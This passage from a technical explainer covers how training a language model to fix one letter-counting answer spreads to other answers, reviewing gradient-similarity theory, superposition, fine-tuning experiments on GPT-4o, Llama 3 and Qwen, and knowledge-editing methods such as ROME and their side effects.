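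**A turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.** Probabilities must add up to 1, so only a candidate's score relative to the others matters. A therefore subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x′, from each candidate's change in score. If the model gives the three candidates 50%, 30% and 20% on "cranberry", the average is −0.011, and the log-probability of "3" rises by 0.081. This transfer raises the probability of "3" from 20% to about 21.7%.

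The same push makes the model less likely to answer correctly for "blueberry", where the right answer is two. If the model initially gives the candidates 30%, 50% and 20%, the probability of "2" falls from 50% to about 48.4%, which is interference. The step makes "3" more likely for both words, but "3" is the right answer for only one of them.

Multiplying the three factors gives a change in the loss on x′ of about −η G(x′)ᵀ K(x′, x) G(x), which is consistent with the dot-product rule. Here G(x′) is the error on x′, measured against the right answer to x′. In the simple case above, transfer happens when the network treats the two questions as similar and both errors need the same correction.

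Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, shows that updating a handwritten-digit classifier on one image changes its answers to others. After one deliberately large weight update on an image of a 4, the network gave more probability to the wrong label, "4", when shown a 9. Its predictions for an image of a 0, which looks much less like a 4, barely changed.

The step on "strawberry" improved "blueberry" in the toy counter but not in the second example, because the two words share different things in each. In the toy counter they share an estimate of the r's in "berry", and in the second example they share a tendency to answer "3". A real model could contain both, and K would reflect the mixture. Narrow training would mainly teach the model to say "3" if most of K came from the questions being of the same kind, and would be more likely to improve counting if most of it came from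 the shared letters.

### Longer answers and penalties

The formula covers a single token of output, which is enough for a model that answers "3" directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, also applies the formula only to the first token of the response. For longer answers, Ren and Sutherland add up the effects of all the tokens in the training answer.

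To test the extended version, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from datasets of preferred and rejected responses. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability the models assigned to various other responses. Rephrasings of the training answer became more likely at first, then less likely. This fits the three factors, because similar answers gain probability early, while G is large, but as G shrinks, the growing probability of the exact training answer leaves less for everything else. Versions of the answer with the words shuffled, which are less similar to it, became less likely throughout.

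Ren and Sutherland also paired each question with the training answer to a different question. These mismatched answers kept becoming more likely during training, though more slowly than the right ones. They suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. In letter counting, the corresponding mistake would be to learn "three" for "strawberry" and then give it for "blueberry".

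Some training methods also lower the probability of wrong answers, which can make another wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely. Suppose the right answer is "3", and a model gives "2" a probability of 60%, "3" 30% and "1" 10%. A developer penalises "1". In the simplified model that Ren analyses, where only the last layer learns, the scores of the other candidates rise in proportion to their current probabilities. With a learning rate of 1 and an internal state of length 1, the probability of "2" rises to about 71%, while "3" falls to about 26% and "1" to about 3%.

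Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The probability taken from the penalised answer goes mainly to whichever other answer was already most likely, and the effect is stronger if the penalised answer was already unlikely. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour one response over another, but if the training runs too long, even the preferred responses become less likely. Ren and Sutherland use the squeezing effect to explain this earlier observation.

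### Unrelated features that share directions

Training a model on one question can change its answers to questions that have something in common with it. It can also change its answers to unrelated questions, because of how networks seem to store information.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a network as representing features, which are properties of the input such as the presence of a dog's snout in a photograph. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal states. If two directions are at right angles, the network can read one feature without picking up any of the other. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions all at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by tolerating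 small overlaps between them, which is called superposition.

The researchers demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, at the corners of a regular pentagon. Overlaps do less harm when features are rare, because overlapping features are then seldom present together.

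In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, the cosine of that angle. Non-neighbouring directions overlap by −0.81. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting noise "interference" when the network runs, but the same overlaps also affect training. Suppose a later part of the network computes a score from the internal state, and a training step raises that score by 1 for inputs containing only the first feature. The step does this by adding the first feature's direction to the score's weights. The score then also rises by 0.31 for an input containing only a neighbouring feature, and falls by 0.81 for an input containing only one of the other two features. These changes are the same whether or not the features are related in meaning.

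Rarity protects features from interference less during a weight update than while the network runs, because a training step on one feature changes the score for another even if the two never occur together. Broad training eventually includes examples of the second feature, which correct the damage, but narrow fine-tuning may never include them.

Chance overlaps are much smaller in large models, which have thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 1.6%. These overlaps are positive about as often as negative, but their effects may not cancel, because an answer that is already good has little room to improve and a change in either direction is more likely to make it worse. A long run of narrow training steps that all push in the same direction could therefore make other answers noticeably worse.

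It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Elhage and colleagues write of their results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Overlap may also depend on how the network was trained. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds, again in toy models, that frequent features tend to be better represented, and that the degree of superposition changes with weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. In language models, researchers have measured a coarser overlap, between the components that matter for different tasks.

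### Where the rule breaks down

The dot-product rule is an approximation for one small step of plain gradient descent, and real fine-tuning departs from it in several ways.

The formula is less accurate for large steps because it leaves out terms that grow with the square of η. In the toy counter, it predicts that the loss on "cranberry" will fall by 0.233, but the loss falls by only 0.178. For "outlaw", it predicts a rise of 0.067, but the actual rise is 0.122. With η = 1 instead of 1/3, even the answer for "strawberry" would get worse, going from 2 to 5.

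The omitted terms matter most for answers that are already right. If the total for "outlaw" had been exactly 0, its gradient would also have been zero and the rule would have predicted no change, but the step would still have raised the total to 0.33. Language models are almost never perfectly certain, so their gradients are rarely exactly zero. For confident correct answers, though, the gradients can be so small that the rule leaves out most of the damage.

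In practice, training steps are often larger than this analysis allows. *Learning threshold neurons via the “edge of stability”* (2022) says that theoretical work usually makes the unrealistic assumption of an extremely small learning rate, and points to experiments in which larger rates produce quite different behaviour.

Over many training steps, the gradients change as the weights change, so a dot product computed before training describes only the first step. The error G changes the most, since it shrinks for every answer the model learns. K can be steadier. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that K stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks with small learning rates. It adds that Ren and Sutherland checked a weaker condition for language model fine-tuning, which is that the relative influence of one example on the others stays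 roughly stable. In Ren's digit network, the ranking of which digits influenced each other most was also fairly stable after an unsettled early phase.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and often changes the weights only a little. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning behaves like learning with a fixed K when a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. The rule should therefore be more reliable for short fine-tuning with small weight changes than for a long run that moves the weights far.

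Developers also usually compute each step from a batch of examples rather than one. The effect on x′ is then −η times the average of its dot products with the examples in the batch. If the batch contains only letter-counting questions, no other kind of question contributes to that average.

Developers commonly train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients and carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. Ren's analysis leaves out both features, and they can reverse the sign of the effect. For example, if a network has two weights, with g(x) = (10, 1) and g(x′) = (1, −5), the dot product is 10 − 5 = 5, so plain gradient descent would give transfer. But on its first step, Adam moves each weight by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. The step then points along (1, 1) instead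 of (10, 1), and its dot product with g(x′) is 1 − 5 = −4, so the loss on x′ rises. To predict the effect of a small Adam step, a developer would have to take the dot product of g(x′) with the change Adam makes to the weights.

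## Training on one letter or counting question and testing on others

The dot-product rule covers one small step, and a fine-tuning run takes many, so researchers have to train a model and test it to find out what a whole run does. Two groups have done this for letter counting. One changed the letter between training and testing, and the other changed the question. Both used models from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but these still seem to be the most direct tests of how this kind of training affects other answers.

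### Training GPT-4o on a single letter

Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, picked at random from a public list with each word length equally common. The model got 1,188 of them (15.25%) wrong. The researchers then picked a second set of the same size, fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set by giving it each word with its number of r's, and tested it on the other. The fine-tuned model got 57 words (0.74%) wrong.

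The researchers also asked this model to count a's and m's in the test words, and they trained two more copies of GPT-4o, one on a and one on m. The failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untuned | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Trained on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

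Each model became almost perfect at the letter it was trained on. Training on "r" also removed 86% of the failures on "m", and training on "m" removed 65% of the failures on "r". Training on either letter left the failures on "a" almost unchanged, although training on "a" roughly halved the failures on "r" and "m".

With 7,790 words, chance in which words were chosen can explain differences of up to about 1 point. The changes on "a" after training on "r" or "m" are smaller than that, and all the other changes are much larger.

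Training on the letter a cut failures on r by 6.8 points, while training on r cut failures on a by only 0.4 points, so a developer can't assume that transfer works equally well in both directions. Under the dot-product rule, two examples affect each other equally in one small step, but the rule doesn't cover error counts after a whole run, so these results don't contradict it.

Conde and colleagues think the model learns how many r's each token contains and can add these up for a new word. They also think it learns, to some extent, to count letters in general, as a person who had learned to count r's could count m's. The first explanation can't account for the transfer to other letters, because a list of r's per token, like the toy counter's weights, would be useless for counting m's. It may still explain part of the improvement on r. If so, the 57 remaining errors should mostly be in words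 with tokens that were rare or missing in the training set. The researchers did not report checking this.

Their illustration of this explanation also contains a slip. They split "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry", which spells "strrawberry" and has four r's. The correct split, which Fu and colleagues give, is "st", "raw" and "berry". The slip doesn't affect the failure rates, since the model used its own tokeniser.

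### What spread to the other letters

Training on r or m did not lower the failure rate for a, which is evidence against the possibility that the other gains came from learning an answer format. Conde and colleagues do not print their question or explain how they scored the answers, so the untuned model may sometimes have replied in a form that the scoring missed. Training on any letter could then have taught it to reply with a plain number, but that would have lowered the failure rate for all three letters. Format could explain the other gains only if both runs also made the model worse at counting a's, by just enough to cancel the benefit.

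The result for the letter "a" is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned to count in general, because a general skill should have helped with "a" too.

Always giving the same answer can't explain the results either. Conde and colleagues do not report how often each count was the correct answer, but letter frequencies allow a rough estimate. In English dictionaries, about 7.6% of letters are r's, 8.5% are a's and 3% are m's. If a word has ten letters and each is independent, the chance that it contains no m is 0.97^10, or 74%. A model that always answered "0" would then be wrong on about 26% of words for m, 55% for r and 59% for a. GPT-4o did much better than this before any training.

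A better shortcut is to answer "1" if the letter is in the word and "0" if it isn't. On the same assumptions, this would fail on about 17% of words for r and 21% for a, but only 3% for m, because few words have two m's. A model could therefore eliminate most of its failures on m by getting better at detecting whether the letter is present, without getting better at adding. So the fall in the failure rate on m from 11.77% to 1.60%, the largest transfer in the experiment, is weak evidence that the model learned to count. The fall on r after training on m is better evidence, because the resulting failure rate of 5.28% is well below the 17% expected from the shortcut.

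GPT-4o may also have been better at counting than its initial scores suggest. Fu and colleagues asked it to list every letter of a word with its count, and it failed on 17% of words, barely more than its failure rate for r alone in the experiment by Conde and colleagues. The two studies used different words, but listing the letters may have helped, as it does when a model counts in writing. If so, training on r may have worked partly by getting the model to use an ability it already had, which could also help it count other letters.

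It is still unclear why a was different. Letter frequency doesn't seem to explain it. Fu and colleagues found that models make more errors on frequent letters because these are more likely to repeat within a word, but r is nearly as frequent as a, and failures on r fell after training on either of the other letters. Perhaps the model handles vowels differently, but a was the only vowel tested. Or perhaps the model has trouble reading "a" in the question as a letter, because in ordinary text it is usually a word. Testing e, which is a vowel but not a word, would help tell these guesses apart.

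Conde and colleagues tested nothing except counting these three letters, so their experiment can't show whether the training made any other answers worse.

### Training Llama 3 on one of four questions

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, looked at transfer between different questions. They used Llama 3, a model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion parameters, and asked it four questions about a word:

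- how many times a given letter occurs in it (3 for the r's in "strawberry")
- whether a given string of letters is part of it ("raw" is, "rae" is not)
- how many letters it has (10)
- how many different letters it has (8)

They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each question, with 10,000 examples, and then tested every copy on all four. The training answers gave detailed reasoning before the result. Xu and Ma used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These are the percentages of right answers:

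| Trained on | Letter occurrences | Substring | Word length | Different letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 34.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
| Letter occurrences | 70.4* | 54.9 | 64.4* | 35.0* |
| Substring | 30.6 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 31.4* |
| Word length | 28.2* | 56.6 | 74.2 | 22.8* |
| Different letters | 45.0* | 56.4 | 39.4* | 87.2* |

The asterisks mark changes from the untuned model that are too large to attribute to chance in which words were tested. The threshold is nearly 6 points for most of the questions, which Xu and Ma tested on 500 words, and just over 4 points for the substring question, which had 1,000 items. The fall from 34.6% to 28.2% is only just large enough for an asterisk.

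Training greatly improved answers on letter occurrences and different letters, but it did not improve answers to the other two questions, even when the model trained on them. Of the twelve effects on questions outside the training data, one was a clear gain, six were losses and five were within sampling error. The gain was on letter occurrences, after training on different letters.

A model that always answered "1" would have scored at least 78% on that test, because the letters occurred 1.22 times on average and always at least once. The trained model scored 70.4%, up from 34.6% before training. Training may have improved Llama 3's counting, or it may have made the model less likely to give numbers that were too high.

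The losses are also hard to interpret because the untuned model's scores depended heavily on how Xu and Ma worded the question. They tried five other wordings of each question, and the untuned model scored from 21.6% to 82.6% on different letters and from 22.4% to 55.4% on letter occurrences. They report the fine-tuned models' scores for only one wording, so the fall in the different-letters score from 57.8% to 35.0% might have been smaller or absent with another. Training may have changed how the model responds to the question without removing its ability to answer.

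Two of the results suggest that the models may have answered the question they were trained on instead of the one they were asked. Training on word length lowered the score for counting different letters by 35.0 points, and training on counting different letters lowered the score for word length by 35.2. A model that confused the two questions would be right only for words without repeated letters. Xu and Ma do not report which wrong numbers the models gave, so this explanation remains a guess. Such confusion would resemble the mismatched answers that Ren and Sutherland found became more likely during training.

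The scoring method may have added to the losses. Xu and Ma generally limited responses to 128 tokens and took the last number in each as the answer. If they applied the same limit to the fine-tuned models, which had learned to write out their reasoning, it may have cut off some responses before the final answer.

They also tested the models on six standard benchmarks:

| Trained on | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) | GPQA (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
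|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 64.3 | 68.6 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 78.9 | 59.1 |
| Letter occurrences | 62.8 | 64.5 | 28.9 | 69.6 | 77.9 | 60.4 |
| Substring | 62.4 | 59.3 | 30.6 | 59.0 | 76.6 | 59.1 |
| Word length | 63.5 | 62.8 | 27.7 | 53.8 | 77.1 | 57.3 |
| Different letters | 60.7 | 59.9 | 28.2 | 54.2 | 72.9 | 57.9 |

Most of these changes are losses, but the benchmarks differ in size, so the same change can be clear on one and meaningless on another. The public version of HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions. If Xu and Ma used all of them, the losses of 9 to 14 points and the 2-point gain after training on letter occurrences are far beyond sampling error. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so none of its changes mean much, and the changes on GPQA are also too small to be meaningful. On GSM8K, only the 6-point loss after training on different letters is large enough to be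 meaningful. The losses on MMLU are small, but three of the four exceed sampling error.

Training this model only on letter occurrences did little damage to its scores on the general benchmarks. The clear losses were on two other questions about the letters of a word.

### Reasoning, related training and tokens

Xu and Ma found that having the model reason first improved its answers more reliably. They compared several methods. In the simplest, the model writes out its steps before answering. In another, self-consistency, it does this several times and gives the most common answer. All the methods helped on all four questions, and GPT-4o came close to 100% accuracy. In one example, Llama 3 counted two a's in "confusable" when it answered directly, but correctly counted one after spelling out the word.

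Rewording the question in four different ways raised GPT-4o's score for letter occurrences from 82.4% to between 89.6% and 93.4%. Rewording doesn't change the model's weights, so GPT-4o must already have had the abilities it needed. That makes it more plausible that Conde and colleagues' training on one letter brought out an existing ability.

Xu and Ma found that models with extra training in mathematics, formal proof or programming counted no better than general models when they answered in ordinary text. The programming models could solve the counting tasks perfectly by writing a short Python program when asked to, but they still failed when asked the question directly.

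Xu and Ma also tested the claim that tokens cause the failures. To break up the usual tokens, they put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of the word, and altered words in ten other ways, such as shuffling the letters. In a separate test, they gave the model each letter of the word as its own token. None of these changes helped consistently across nine models, and some made the scores worse. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation is not the cause.

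That conclusion is too strong, because the models had learned from text in multi-letter tokens and nobody had retrained them to use single letters. The byte-based model of Zhang and colleagues did improve with such retraining. Xu and Ma's result shows only that separating the letters isn't enough to fix a model that has already learned from tokens.

Their second argument is against the idea that models have seen too little text at the level of letters. When they gave the models film reviews and other short texts spelled out letter by letter, the models could still tell positive texts from negative ones with only a small loss of accuracy. This shows that the models can recognise words from their letters, but recognising a word doesn't require counting.

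Later evidence supports a weaker version of their view. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the letters in English words, reports that accuracy falls steadily as words get longer, while the number of tokens in a word and their average length matter little. But when the task is to find where a letter is in a word, performance was most closely related to the length of the token containing that letter. Questions about letters can therefore be hard for different reasons, which also makes it less likely that training on one will help with all the others.

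### A 2026 model trained on fifteen letters

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of November 2025 answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but failed on slight variations. For example, Gemini miscounted when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The examples are selected screenshots, so they don't show how common such failures were.

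Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent counterpart to the fine-tuning experiments in *Beyond Owls*. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model with public weights, to count how often a letter appears in a list of 11 to 13 words, using 39,600 examples that covered 15 letters. On 3,300 new examples, with every count from 0 to 10 equally common, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 97.6%. Always giving the same number would score 9.1%, so the model must have learned much more than which numbers to favour.

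The result is also evidence against format as a general explanation, because the question given to the untuned model already included an instruction to answer with just the number. Dubiński and colleagues tried to get the same improvement with instructions, such as telling the model to go through the text one character at a time or warning it that models usually count too few. The best instruction raised accuracy only to 29.8%, and giving the model solved examples lowered it.

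They had more success with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal state while it runs. They tuned the list on counting examples and added it at the last token of every question, which raised accuracy to 48.8%. Because the list was the same for every question, it couldn't contain the letters of any particular word, so the extra right answers must have drawn on information about the letters that the model already had. This fits Datta and colleagues' view that models hold better information about letter counts than their answers reflect, but it doesn't show that a late layer suppresses the count.

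The improvement from ordinary training could spread through unrelated text. Dubiński and colleagues had the trained model answer 11,000 general instructions, after removing anything about counting letters or spelling, and then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. In a second version, where they trained only the attention weights of both models, it reached 59.8%. The accuracy of a control copy, which learned from the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%.

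The two sets of answers differed only in whether the model that wrote them had trained on letter counting, so that training must have changed its answers to unrelated instructions, even if no reader would notice. The effect did not carry over to a model from a different family, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which scored 9.8% before training on the same kind of answers and 9.5% after. Nemotron could learn the task directly, reaching 80.9% when trained on counting examples. Dubiński and colleagues say it is unclear why this kind of transfer is strong in some cases and weak in others.

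The experiment doesn't answer the questions that the 2024 models raised, because the researchers tested only the 15 letters they had used in training. They didn't ask the trained model about other letters, word length or any other property of a word.

### A new letter and a new question

The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 are compatible. Conde and colleagues changed only the letter to be counted, so the task stayed the same, and the right answers were still small numbers. Xu and Ma changed the kind of thing the model had to count. For "strawberry", the right answer goes from 3 to 8 when the question changes from the number of r's to the number of distinct letters, so what the model learns for one question can easily harm its answers to the other. Training on letter occurrences could improve the answers for every letter and still make the model worse at counting distinct letters.

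The experiments also differ in other ways, and any of these could have affected the results:

- GPT-4o was much better at the task to begin with. It could answer almost perfectly after reasoning, so training may have had more existing ability to bring out than it did in Llama 3.
- Conde and colleagues trained each copy on one letter, while Xu and Ma chose the letter at random from each word. Xu and Ma's model had therefore practised on many letters, and they had no letter left out of training to test.
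- Conde and colleagues describe giving the model the word and its count. Xu and Ma's training answers included reasoning, which may have taught the model a particular series of steps that it then applied to the wrong question.
- Neither group reports repeating a training run. Two runs on the same data can give different models, and the sampling errors above do not include that variation.

A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train several copies of one model with public weights on the same words, some to count r's and others to count different letters. For each letter, half the copies would learn to answer with just a number, and the other half to spell out the word first. Another set of copies would train on the same questions with the untuned model's own answers, rewritten in the same formats, to show how much of any improvement came from the format alone.

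The researchers would then test every copy on all four of Xu and Ma's questions, in several wordings, and on letters not in the training data, including other vowels. For the counting questions, they could use Acharya and colleagues' final test design, which has 66 items for each combination of four word lengths and three counts, or 792 in total. With that many items, a difference of about 5 points between two copies would be more than sampling error. Training each copy several times would show how much the results vary between runs, and repeating everything with a larger model would show whether initial ability matters.

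If the copies trained on r improved on m but got worse at counting the different letters in a word, whichever form their answers took, the change of question would explain the two studies' different results. If only the copies that learned to spell out their reasoning got worse, the training answers would be the more likely cause. If the copies trained on the untuned model's answers improved on m almost as much as those trained on correct counts, most of the apparent transfer between letters would have come from learning how to reply.

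## Correcting a single answer

Conde and colleagues trained on thousands of examples, as did Xu and Ma, but a developer who wants to fix only "strawberry" has one. Two lines of research have studied changes this small, and their results seem to conflict. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model states one fact differently, but its answers about related facts often don't change to match. Reinforcement learning on a single maths problem, however, has doubled a small model's score on hundreds of other problems.

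### Writing one fact into the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact so that they could change the fact there. They split each fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" applied a form of activation patching to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the tokens naming each fact's subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers contributed most of the effect at that token.

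A feed-forward block contains two matrices of weights, and the researchers' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second one, W. They treat W as a lookup table. The list of numbers that enters it is a key k, which identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. An edit takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, and average the keys at the name's last token. The result is k\*.
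2. **Find the value.** Search for an output v\* that makes the model complete the sentence with the new object. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to preserve its other associations with the subject.
3. **Change the matrix** so that k\* now produces v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same correction, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

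share(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Suppose keys have only two entries and k\* is (1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each receive half of the correction. Now suppose the first direction is much more common in ordinary text, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Their shares become 0.2 and 0.8. ROME therefore shifts the side effects away from common keys and towards rare ones.

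### Paraphrases and neighbouring subjects

Researchers usually judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, whether it also does so for paraphrases, and whether facts that should not change stay the same. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to make these tests harder. One of its edits changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After this edit, the model should still place other physicists, such as Robert Millikan, in physics.

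For the first two measures, the score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, the true object has to stay ahead. On GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| Method | Edited question | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
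| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The second row is closest to simply training a model on "strawberry". Fine-tuning on one fact corrected that fact every time, but the model also gave the new answer for many neighbouring subjects. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the score for neighbours fell from 83.0 to 10.3. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the model then failed to give the new answer to half of the paraphrased prompts.

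This damage did not show up on an older test, which uses a randomly chosen unrelated fact instead of a neighbour. With every method, the edited model scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model. A developer who checks a patch with unrelated questions could easily conclude that it had no side effects.

ROME does well on all three measures, but a model can pass them without ever producing the new object, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. Meng and colleagues also found that an edit works in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". They did not study numerical knowledge, so applying ROME to letter counts is an extrapolation.

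### Consequences that fail to follow

A corrected fact usually implies others. If "strawberry" has three r's, it has seven letters that are not r, and more r's than "blueberry". Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers about the facts that follow from it. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should then also name Prince as the brother's sibling and, because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, include the brother when asked for the siblings of the label's founder. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother.

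The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only test questions for which the model had known the necessary facts beforehand. They compared ROME with MEMIT, which extends it to many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and method. For GPT-2, the percentages of right answers included:

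| What the question tests | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences (the brother's sibling is Prince) | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Indirect references to the subject (siblings of the label's founder) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

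Edits did carry over to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. The model had answered all the questions in the table's last row correctly before the edit, but it got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards. This may be because ROME's key stands for the subject and not for the question, so the new value enters the model's processing whenever the subject comes up. The neighbour test would not detect this, because neighbours have different keys.

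In samples of 200 ROME failures for each of three models, the model kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer ("unknown"), gave a different wrong answer, or produced unrelated text.

Many of the edits were deliberately false, which may make their consequences harder for a model to learn, since the edits contradict what it has already learned. But Cohen and colleagues also used true facts newer than the models' training data, and the editing methods had trouble with those too.

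Putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", gave better results without changing any weights. Averaged over the whole benchmark, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and by more than 10 points on the larger GPT-NeoX. A model can combine a sentence in its prompt with other facts as it answers, which may be why companies find it so convenient to fix errors by adding instructions to system prompts.

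### Gradient similarity between facts

The dot-product rule suggests an explanation for which consequences follow. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested it on facts. For two questions with their original answers, they computed the gradient of each answer's probability and took the cosine of the angle between them:

gradient similarity = g(x)·g(x′) / (|g(x)| |g(x′)|)

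This is the dot product divided by the product of the gradients' sizes, so it runs from −1 to 1. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT, and found a correlation of up to 0.85 between this similarity and how well each consequence of an edit followed.

The measure probably predicts less than that number suggests. The results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A correlation across two clusters can be high even if similarity predicts little within either one.

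After an edit to make models say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also wrongly completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and the gradient similarity was higher for "Syria" than for the correct consequence, "Arabic". In a Chinese-English model, edits in one language mostly didn't change answers in the other, and the gradient similarities were close to zero.

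Qin and colleagues describe all three failures as cases of low similarity, but in the negation case, high similarity led the model to repeat the answer to a question where it was wrong. Two questions can depend on the same weights but need different answers, as with "strawberry" and "blueberry". A model patched on "strawberry" might likewise say "three" when asked how many letters in the word are not r.

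For facts that should have stayed unchanged, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer, which limits the measure's usefulness to a developer worried about side effects. This result doesn't refute the dot-product rule, because the rule describes small gradient steps, and ROME and MEMIT compute their weight changes differently.

### When an edit breaks the model

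Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit can ruin a model. After they edited GPT-J to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it could no longer write coherent text.

To search for more cases, the researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text. The unedited models had perplexities between 37 and 68, and the researchers counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Single ROME edits from CounterFact caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2. The researchers tried every record in the dataset, so these were fewer than 0.4% of the edits to each model. The most damaged models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests and almost never predicted the last word of a passage correctly.

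In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of a harmful edit was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt. In Llama 2, it was often a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." In the one collapse that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the edit had changed the weights much more than a harmless edit did. ROME's formula could produce such a large change because it divides by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, and a very small divisor would make the update very large. Yang and colleagues left the cause to later work.

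They also applied 107 of these harmful edits in a row and, separately, 107 ordinary ones. Nearly every method they tried broke the models within 60 of the harmful edits. After the ordinary edits, Llama 2's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68.1% to 67.3% with ROME, to 49.2% with MEMIT, and to almost zero with fine-tuning on one fact at a time, even with a limit on weight changes. A developer who fine-tuned this model to fix wrong answers one by one could therefore wipe out its accuracy on this task in about a hundred patches, even if each patch corrected its intended answer.

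The usual test for side effects checks whether an edit changes the model's answers to unrelated questions, and it can miss a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL got a perfect score because the answer to an unrelated question stayed the same, but the model's perplexity rose to 6,275. Another edit failed the same kind of test but left perplexity at its original level.

### Edits confined to unused directions

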